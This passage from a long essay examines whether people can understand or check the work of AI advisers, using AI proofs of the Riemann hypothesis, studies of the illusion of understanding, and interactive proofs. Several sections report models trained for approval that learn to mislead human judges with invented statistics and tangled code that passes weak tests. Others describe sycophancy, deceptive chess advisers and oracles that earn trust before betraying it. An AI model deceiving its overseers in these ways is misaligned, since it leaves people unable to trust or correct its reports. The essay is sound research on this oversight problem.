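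Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even people who care only about practical uses need to understand the mathematics, because otherwise they don't know what to ask. This applies to any oracle. Engineers who want to know when a model of turbulence will fail first have to turn that into a precise mathematical question, and they can easily choose one whose answer is true but no help.

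Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving people who find a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that has gone to those who prove open problems. At present a mathematician who spends a year making an AI's proof readable may get little recognition for it.

### Poor writing or real complexity?

Litt, who works at the University of Toronto, gives two possible reasons why people might be unable to understand an AI's proof. The explanation may be poor, in which case he says many mathematicians would try to decipher the proof, and AI could help. Or the proof may be too complex for anyone to get through in a lifetime. Mathematicians would then be surer of something they already believed, Litt says, but their lives would hardly change.

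Litt said this before Alpöge's announcement, when the question was hypothetical. At first the Riemann proof looked like the second case. Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said the figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage".

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and one of about 76,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original and passed independent checks. At ten seconds a line, the 76,000-line version would take 211 hours to read, or a little over five working weeks. So more than 99% of the original's length was not due to the difficulty of the theorems.

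Another proof from 2026 was shortened even further. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a 49-page proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it rules out zeros to the right of some line, but not all the way down to ½. A few weeks later Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page. A further preprint, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives another proof and cites OpenAI's.

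These cases fit Litt's first explanation, but a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. A line of compact code can take much longer than ten seconds to understand, and a proof that takes half a page for Radziwiłł might take fifty for a student. Some theorems may have no short proof. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to shorten the Riemann proof to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. A specialist would still need years to work through 10,000 pages.

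Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI will find proofs and also come to explain them better than people do. Language models have patiently explained things to him that he didn't know, even in his own field, and he thinks they could break down a complicated new proof in the same way. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, likewise expects researchers to take a machine's proof apart and study it one piece at a time.

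So far AI has done much better at shortening proofs than at explaining them. A program that shortens a proof can use Lean to check the proof after each change. There is no such test for whether an explanation makes sense to a person. The language models that explained how to find faults in circuits wrote well-organised text that taught people nothing extra.

### Digesting the Riemann proof

Mathematicians could describe the outline of the proof within days. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three parts.

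1. The hard part is an upper limit. It says that a certain sum over primes up to x, after subtracting its expected value, stays below x^(1/2 + ε) throughout some very long ranges of x, where ε can be as small as you like.
2. A zero in the wrong place would break that limit. If there were a zero with real part ¾, it would add a wave of height about x^(3/4) to the sum. At x = 100,000,000 that is a million, while the square root of x is only 10,000. Waves rise as well as fall, so an upper limit is enough to exclude them.
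3. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side. A zero with real part ¼ has a partner with real part ¾, so ruling out the right-hand side rules out the left as well.

Specialists already understood the second and third parts well. The new ideas are in the first. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of them is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In a simple case, these two constraints are enough to determine a number, since a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies strictly between −1,024 and 1,024 must be zero. To build the objects, the proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the chain's length of about √x links, which is about 10,000 when x = 100,000,000.

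Nobody has yet written out the first part in full in a form that people have read and confirmed. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has made some progress with *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide he wrote with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them.

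*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a shorter route through the second part. Olga Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that it is enough to look at the sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. If a weighted average of those values stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis follows. The note doesn't prove that the average stays below the ceiling, which is partly why it is six pages long. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) adds that Holtz wrote it with help from ChatGPT.

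| Version | Length | Has a computer checked it? | Main obstacle for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's code | 17.4 million lines | Yes | Far too long, with much that is unnecessary |
| Sernau's readable code | about 300,000 lines | Yes | Still code, and about five months' reading |
| Sernau's compact code | about 76,000 lines | Yes | Still code, and very dense |
| An online project's exposition | 1,687 pages | No | AI did much of the writing, and no full human review yet |
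| Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | No | AI did much of the writing, and no full human review yet |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | No | Leaves the thirteen hypotheses unproved |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | No | Leaves out the hard upper limit |

The computer-checked versions are the hardest to read, and the readable ones either leave out the hardest part or still need a full human review. The Navier–Stokes comparison showed why people can't assume that a readable version is right just because the code is. When an AI writes an exposition of code that nobody has read, a mistake in the exposition could easily go unnoticed. Readers can check individual steps against the code, which the long expositions link to, but this takes a good deal of work.

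On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the proof to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Its code takes three published theorems as given, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. A company can extend a proof with AI before anyone understands it, so this result doesn't show how well people understand the original proof.

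### Proofs that people have built on

The clearest case of an AI proof that taught mathematicians something began in May 2026, when one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Suppose you mark n points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, spaced one unit apart, give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can't grow much faster than the number of points. More exactly, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs should be less than n^1.01 once n is large enough.

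OpenAI lists five papers that followed, and one of them disproves another famous conjecture. If you add the numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs, allowing a number to pair with itself, you get only 19 different sums, but if you multiply them you get 42 different products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set, one of the two counts must be almost as big as the square of the set's size. Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and two colleagues have now shown that this is false for real numbers.

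The other papers apply related ideas to distances in grids, a problem about functions of two variables, and theoretical computer science. One shows that finding the two points furthest apart in a collection takes a long time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. In October OpenAI disproved the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which follows from the strong one. The strong one is therefore also false, so the paper no longer shows how long the task takes.

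Anyone can cite a theorem without understanding its proof, but a person who uses the idea behind a disproof against a different conjecture has come close to passing a transfer test. It isn't a clean test, because the person may have had help from AI and nobody controlled the conditions.

Something similar happened with the zeros of the zeta function before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In August Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied Claude's paper and wrote a concise note for experts. Others quickly took up the work, as the references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) show. By September Lamzouri had a new proof that more than two thirds of the zeros are on the line and "simple", meaning that the function has a non-zero slope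 there. By October Knausgård had raised the figure to 67.35%.

People may have absorbed this result sooner than the Navier–Stokes proof because it was far more modest, but it also reached them after two people had understood and rewritten it. The work has kept some of its value since November because Alpöge's proof puts all the zeros on the line but doesn't imply that they are all simple.

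## How can people tell understanding from the feeling of understanding?

A mathematician who reads a clear, short guide to a proof of 17 million lines may feel that the proof now makes sense, even if the guide contains a mistake. People mostly judge their understanding of something by how clear it seems, and psychologists have found that this impression is often wrong.

### Why the feeling misleads

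In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", the belief that you can explain how something works in more detail than you really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure.

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
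3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, showing how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated themselves higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated themselves less on facts, such as the names of capital cities, and on film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that the drop in ratings doesn't happen just because difficult writing tasks make people more modest.

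People can feel that they understand a zip when they only know how to use it. Nearly everyone knows that pulling the slider up closes it. Explaining why requires knowing that each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and that the slider brings the two rows together at an angle, so that each bump drops into a hollow opposite. Once the rows are parallel, the bumps can't get out until a wedge in the slider forces the rows apart. Someone who knows this can predict that a zip will come open behind a worn slider, even if every tooth is sound. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may instead answer the easier question of how to use it.

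The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is no guide to whether an explanation is true. He attributed much of the feeling to overconfidence and to hindsight, which makes an outcome seem obvious once you know it. In an example from 1949, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed some findings from a survey of American soldiers but reversed every one. He wrote, for instance, that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities. Readers could easily explain this by supposing that country life had accustomed the men to hardship. Lazarsfeld then disclosed that he had reversed the findings.

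*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match what they actually understand, and that we should take seriously the possibility that this happens in science too.

### Other people's understanding, and the machine's

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) applies these findings to scientists who use AI. People benefit from belonging to a community whose members know things they don't, but they often mistake the community's understanding for their own. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, with no basis for doing so. People who search the internet for explanations similarly confuse what they can look up with what they know.

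Messeri and Crockett expect AI to encourage three illusions. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may believe they understand it, which is the illusion of explanatory depth. But a model can predict something without identifying its cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Scientists may also test mainly the hypotheses that suit AI tools while believing they are exploring every possible hypothesis. For example, a psychologist who replaces volunteers with simulated people can study what the simulated people write but not how people behave in a crowd. Finally, scientists may believe that an AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

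The first of these illusions has experimental support, while the other two are mostly forecasts about how research will change. Messeri and Crockett also argue that better AI won't remove the illusions and may make them worse, because people will trust it more. This is plausible for explanatory depth, since a more accurate answer doesn't make the reader any better at explaining it.

### Experiments with language models

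In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants averaged about 13 correct answers, around three more than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they overestimated their own scores by about four. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 452 people, which included its own group without AI and paid participants for judging their performance accurately.

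These people were judging answers they had produced with a machine's help, and the result can be different when people are tested on what they have learned. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and on average they did better than they expected. Those who had learned without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

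The same experiment tested whether learners' confidence was a useful guide to which of their answers were right. If you picked one right answer and one wrong answer by the same learner, the learner had been more confident of the right one about 75% of the time without AI and 70% of the time with it. Guessing would give 50%. So feeling right is some evidence of being right, at least on questions like these. That counts against the strongest reading of Trout's argument, though not against the claim that a false explanation can feel right.

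People overrate their grasp of how a zip works but underrate their test scores, possibly because a test gives them something definite to judge. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) points out that you can predict your performance only on a task you know about. It treats the illusion of understanding as something different, a mistaken belief about how well you have understood an explanation. A student could predict a quiz score correctly and still wrongly think there is nothing more to grasp.

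Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) describes seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web searches, then wrote advice on it. Those who had used AI summaries wrote thinner advice, even when both groups had seen the same facts. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from rated the AI group's advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

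The feeling of understanding can be accurate. *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* reports that people who used AI learned less than people who searched the web, and also felt they had learned less. Melumad and Yun think that finding and combining sources makes people learn more deeply. However, they measured learning by the quality of written advice, which is quite different from a transfer test. Contractor and Reyes found that students allowed to use AI did better on tests afterwards. People who ask an AI questions for half an hour may well learn more than people who read one summary.

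In other studies, how people felt about their learning did not match how well they performed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

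Explanations reliably make people feel better informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how an AI system had reached its decisions. When a language model explained the charts, people rated their understanding and their trust in the charts more highly. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners who received explanations of their mistakes rated their own learning a third of a standard deviation higher than learners who saw only the correct answer. Ratings from learners who received Socratic questioning were half a standard deviation higher still. Such ratings can't show that an explanation worked. Ai and colleagues think the explanations of circuit faults got high ratings without teaching anything extra because the grading criteria did not penalise complexity. The experts' explanations, by contrast, had concentrated on the main rule.

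Fluent answers may make it harder for people to notice what they haven't understood. A learner who struggles with a clumsy textbook notices the difficulty and rereads the page. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers remove many of these signs of difficulty, so people, especially novices, accept answers they should check.

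### Rewarding explanations that satisfy

An AI adviser can learn to produce the feeling of understanding without anyone intending it. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

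Suppose a model can explain something in two ways. One explanation is correct but admits some doubt, and raters approve of it 60% of the time. The other is smooth but wrong, and raters approve of it 70% of the time. Training on these ratings will favour the wrong one. If the raters had time to check and approved of the wrong explanation only 20% of the time, the same training would favour the correct one.

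Raters do have such weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match their existing beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on people directly. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether that answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program the model had written, and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after training for approval. Training for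 the reading task used two different rewards.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specially made reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that the reading model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points. After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. It once made up economic statistics that a reader cited as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests the students tried.

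Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had been trained on only the opening of each passage. In about 87% of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards never saw the passage, so it could judge arguments only by how good they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

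They repeated only the first of the three cases and did not repeat the tests on people. A commenter on the forum post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Jiaxin Wen defends the original conditions as realistic. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

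The dispute is useful for judging advisers because it shows that what matters is whether whoever gives the reward can recognise a right answer. If they can, training for approval can teach a model to be right. People who rate explanations of something nobody has worked out are in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage, or the diamond's owners who saw only the camera's picture.

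### More persuasive and less accurate

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Most of the models were told to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They also used an AI with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, and its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

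Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence was most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing them to be persuasive. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values were less effective than supplying facts, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the instruction to supply facts also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

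Training had a similar effect. When the researchers had open models choose whichever of at least a dozen possible replies seemed most likely to persuade, the models became 2.3 points more persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. With the most persuasive combination of methods, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six to seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. Someone who hears 22 claims in nine minutes has about 25 seconds to think about each.

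When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so people were not responding to the falsehoods themselves. Larger models with the same basic training were both more persuasive and more accurate, so an adviser doesn't have to give up accuracy to be persuasive. The errors increased when developers or instructions pushed a model to produce as much convincing material as possible.

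These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and changing someone's political opinion is different from teaching them how something works. But a person who has just heard twenty relevant facts may easily feel that they now understand the issue. The change in opinion can also last, as 36% to 42% of the shift caused by GPT-4o remained a month later.

### What works better than asking people how they feel

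The simplest test is to explain the idea without looking at the adviser's explanation. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults recognise their illusion of understanding when they try to give an explanation. A learner can do this alone with a sheet of paper. It reveals gaps, such as not knowing what holds a zip's teeth together, but it can't reveal an error that the learner shares with the adviser. A fluent speaker may also repeat the adviser's phrases without being able to use them, and some skilled people understand more than they can put into words.

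Predicting new cases is harder to fake. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people a language model's answer to a question and asked them to predict its answers to related questions. People predicted better when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, though how much better depended heavily on how the researchers produced the related questions. This result is more encouraging than Chromik's, and it means explanations can sometimes give people more than a feeling of understanding.

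Researchers can always get the answers for such a test by putting the new question to the model. But the test measures how well people understand the model. If the model wrongly predicts that heavier stones fall faster, someone who understands it perfectly will correctly predict its wrong answer about a new pair of stones. To find out whether people understand falling stones, researchers have to compare people's predictions with how stones actually fall.

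A delay helps because people easily mistake what is fresh in their minds for what they have learned. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students study a short text over four periods. Some read it in all four, while others read it in the first and spent the other three trying to recall it. Five minutes later the rereaders remembered more, 83% against 71%. After a week the rereaders remembered 40% and the others 61%, although the rereaders had been more confident that they would remember the text. The experiment tested memory. To test understanding, the delayed questions also have to cover new cases. The learner also has to answer without AI, or the score will partly reflect the machine's ability, as the Turkish students' practice scores did.

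However, a learner who does badly on a delayed test may have understood the explanation at the time and then forgotten it. Delayed tests are also too slow for someone who needs to act on advice the same day.

The remaining remedy is for developers to reward the adviser for how well learners later do on their own, and ignore how much they liked the lesson. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a related change, in which feedback comes after a simulation of the advice's consequences. Neither method rewards an adviser for what a person has learned.

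Learning is also much harder to measure than approval, which a user can give in a second by clicking a thumbs-up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a learning gain of 0.3 standard deviations, which is typical of the tutoring trials, a developer would need about 175 learners in each of two groups. Detecting a gain of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600 per group.

The adviser might also learn to teach to the test, like the teacher who showed only two strengths of brine and never explained why the egg floats. The test would have to include changes that make such shortcuts fail, and the adviser must not know in advance what those changes will be.

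### When nobody has the answers

All these remedies work best when someone already knows the answers. If the AI that gave the explanation also has to mark the test, a high score shows only that the learner agrees with the AI.

People can sometimes test their understanding by using it to make predictions. If an adviser explains why a new alloy cracks, engineers can use the explanation to predict which of ten untested samples will crack under load, write their predictions down and then test the samples. In mathematics, readers of a new proof can predict which of its results would fail without a certain assumption, then check their prediction against a counterexample that a computer can verify. Neither method is much help with subjects such as pensions, where results take a long time to appear, or with moral questions.

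Even without knowing the right answers, researchers can find out whether an explanation has conveyed anything definite. They could give it to ten people separately and ask each to predict the same new cases. If the predictions are scattered, most of the ten have not understood the explanation, however clear they found it. If all ten make the same predictions, and people who haven't read the explanation do not, the readers have learned something from the adviser. But if the explanation is wrong, they may all have learned the same mistake.

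## Can people check advice they do not understand?

A person can sometimes be sure that an adviser is right without knowing why. Suppose you are red-green colour-blind and own two balls that look identical to you. A friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, you show your friend the balls, put them behind your back, toss a coin in secret to decide whether to swap them, and bring them out again. Your friend then says whether you swapped them.

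If the balls are identical, your friend can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about 1 in a million, so after 20 correct answers you can be almost certain that your friend can tell the balls apart. But you still don't know which one is red, and you couldn't sort a third ball.

The test also proves slightly less than your friend claimed. If one ball had a small scratch, your friend could pass the test with two green balls. You would have to rule out scratches and make sure there was no mirror behind you.

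### Proofs that convince without explaining

Computer scientists call a procedure like this an interactive proof. A verifier with limited abilities questions a prover that may be far more capable and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but even the most capable prover has only a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues.

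Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a mathematical version of the ball test, with the wizard Merlin as the prover and King Arthur as the verifier. Arthur has two networks, each of 10,000 points joined by lines. Merlin claims that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Arthur can't try every relabelling, since even ten points can be labelled in 3,628,800 ways. Instead he secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. If the networks were the same, the shuffled copy would look the same whichever he had picked, and Merlin would have to guess.

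Adi Shamir later worked out which questions the method can settle. Roughly, a powerful enough prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. For example, Merlin could convince Arthur that the first player can always win the board game Hex from a certain position, even on a board far too large for Arthur to analyse.

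In the network test, Merlin tells Arthur only which network Arthur picked, and Arthur already knew that. Arthur therefore learns only that Merlin's claim is true, which makes the test a zero-knowledge proof. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) gives the example of 1,013,883,390,263,903, which is 32,722,259 × 30,984,517. You could prove that this number has a factor ending in 7 by revealing the factors, which would be an ordinary certificate. With a zero-knowledge proof, you could convince people of the same thing while keeping the factors secret.

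Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove a huge range of claims without revealing the full proof. Suppose you have coloured a map with only three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A sceptic may doubt you, because some maps need four colours. Their method lets you prove it without showing the whole map.

1. You swap the three colours around at random, so that red might become blue everywhere, and cover each country with a card.
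2. The sceptic chooses two neighbouring countries, and you uncover them.
3. If their colours match, you have failed. If not, you cover them, swap the colours around again and repeat.

The sceptic sees only two different colours in a random arrangement, and so learns nothing about your colouring. But if the colouring has a fault, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, and on a map with 100 borders the sceptic has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding it in each round. Your chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is then at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

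This also works for theorems. For any theorem and any limit on length, a computer can draw a map that can be coloured with three colours only if the theorem has a proof within that limit. Encryption replaces the cards. Aaronson imagined somebody who has proved the Riemann hypothesis and wants to convince the experts before anyone can steal the credit. The experts would become certain that this person had a proof but learn nothing about it except a limit on its length. People who only ran a checker on Alpöge's code learned just as little about why the hypothesis is true.

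Checking can also be quick. Aaronson describes a theorem by which anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a verifier becomes confident it is correct after reading 10 or 20 bits, chosen at random in a particular way. A proof may therefore be easy to check even if it is far too long to read and impossible for people to understand.

### Which questions have this form?

All these methods need a question with an exact meaning, such as one about a number, a computer program or a position in a game. Even then, some claims are easier to check than others. If an adviser offers a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometres, you can check its length by adding up the distances. If it claims that no shorter route exists, you can't confirm that from the route alone. An interactive proof could convince you, but the adviser might need an impractical amount of computing to give one.

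The ball test also works outside mathematics, when someone claims to tell things apart. Suppose an AI is said to detect a disease from scans years before symptoms appear. Doctors can give it old scans, in random order, from patients whose later health they know. If it does much better than guessing, they have good evidence that it can tell the scans apart, even if nobody knows what it is detecting. But as with the scratched ball, it might be detecting something other than the disease, such as the type of scanner used at a hospital with many sick patients.

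Most advice on important matters can't be stated exactly or tested repeatedly. A government can't raise the retirement age 20 times, with a secret coin toss each time, to find out whether its adviser can tell good reforms from bad ones.

### Can people judge a superhuman plan?

Much of the dispute about oracles concerns plans. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell by inspecting a superhuman AI's plan whether it is good, because the AI considers options they would never think of and the plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. If people could fully foresee an AI's plans in some field, he argues, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. A deceptive AI could also choose what to show them.

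Yudkowsky compares a plan that people do not understand to an air conditioner design sent to the thirteenth century. People then could have studied the design and still not known why cold air would come out, because it relies on physics that nobody had yet discovered. *Dreams of Friendliness* adds that an oracle trying only to answer correctly may not consider what its answers will lead to, so it might give a working design without warning of any harm the design would cause.

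Paul Christiano replies that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with. Physicists who could never have invented general relativity can confirm that it fits the observations. Testing a computer chip is also far easier than designing one.

Critics of this reply say that checking gets harder when someone is trying to mislead you. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, and Kempe had not been trying to hide it. Christiano agrees that a designer could try to make a chip that seems useful but isn't. He thinks this would be much harder than making a useful chip, and that it would be easier than either for somebody else to recognise an argument that the chip is useless.

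Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that checking is generally easy. Computer scientists often say that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but they usually mean NP problems, which are defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. Choosing the best fridge is not such a problem. Even if an AI gave you a formal proof that a certain fridge was best for you, the proof would have to make an assumption about your long-run values that you might not know yourself well enough to check. Wentworth thinks most household goods have faults that buyers miss because they don't know what to look for. For example, a badly placed screen seems fine until your neck hurts, and even then you may not suspect the screen.

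One commenter objects that Christiano said only that checking is easier than producing, and adds that a flawed fridge is still better than one you would build yourself. Wentworth replies that in AI safety, a single essential property that is hard to check makes it unsafe to hand over the work.

Checking a plan can be much easier than producing it and still be too hard. If producing a plan would take people a million years of work and checking it would take a hundredth as long, checking it would still take 10,000 years.

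The air conditioner example partly supports both sides. People in the thirteenth century could have switched one on and felt the cold air without understanding the design. But manufacturers filled many cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years before scientists worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, an effect nobody had thought to test for. People can often check that a plan has the effect they asked for, but Yudkowsky is right that they can't check for effects they have never considered.

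### Chess players with lying advisers

In 2023, users of an internet forum tested whether a weaker chess player could use advice from stronger players who might be lying. In the first game, described in *Deception Chess*, a player called Alex faced a computer program that was probably stronger than him. He had three advisers, all much better players than he was. One was honest, and the other two were trying to make him lose.

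Alex won. He judged each suggested move on its merits instead of trying to work out who was lying. He treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided positions that looked risky. He thought he played better than he would have alone, and that judging moves was much easier than finding them. But at the end he gave one of the deceivers a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

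Alex was also lucky, because that deceiver gave good advice for most of the game, planning to betray him later, and the program played so badly that the chance never came. The deceiver made up a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to talk him out of a move that all three advisers thought was best. A computer later showed that the queen really could have been trapped. Near the end, the honest adviser found a simple way to win, but Alex rejected it because it looked like a sacrifice.

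A second game, with a beginner, had the opposite result. One of the liars told him to take a rook, and the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The player was short of time and took the rook. He lost his queen as a result, and soon the game. He was too inexperienced to follow a line of play for more than a move or two, so the honest adviser had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as well.

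Two games are little evidence, and the beginner was also confused about how to write down moves. But the difference between the games makes sense, because an honest adviser can prove a point only by reducing it to something the player can see, so it can prove less to a weaker player, who sees less.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* proposed training friendly and deceptive chess oracles, along with a weaker program that receives their advice, over millions of games. Researchers could then find out how likely an oracle has to be friendly before its advice is worth considering. If the weaker program learned to ignore any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be worse news for people than if the limit were 20%. A friendly oracle might also have to avoid the strongest move, which can look so odd that the player would distrust it.

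The proposal includes a game that shows when an oracle can earn trust. Suppose you may open two of 1,000 doors, and an oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides £100, another hides £10, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly oracle will send you to the £100 first, but a deceptive one won't, because it would be giving you £100 for the chance to cheat you out of only £10. So if the first door hides the £100, you can trust the second suggestion.

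If there is also a trap that costs you £1,000 when it is the second door you open, a deceptive oracle will give you £100 to gain your trust and then send you to the trap. Finding the £100 is therefore no longer evidence of which kind of oracle you have. Following the oracle's second suggestion gains you £10 if it is friendly and loses you £1,000 if it is deceptive, so doing so is worthwhile only if the chance that it is friendly is more than about 99%.

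### Letting two AIs argue

If people can't judge an AI's advice on their own, another AI might help them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one is right. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

For example, suppose two AIs disagree about the sum of a million numbers, and a judge has to decide who is right. Each AI states a total for the first half of the list and a total for the second. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge asks them to divide that half in the same way. After 20 such steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to settle the dispute. It is less clear how to divide a dispute in ordinary arguments.

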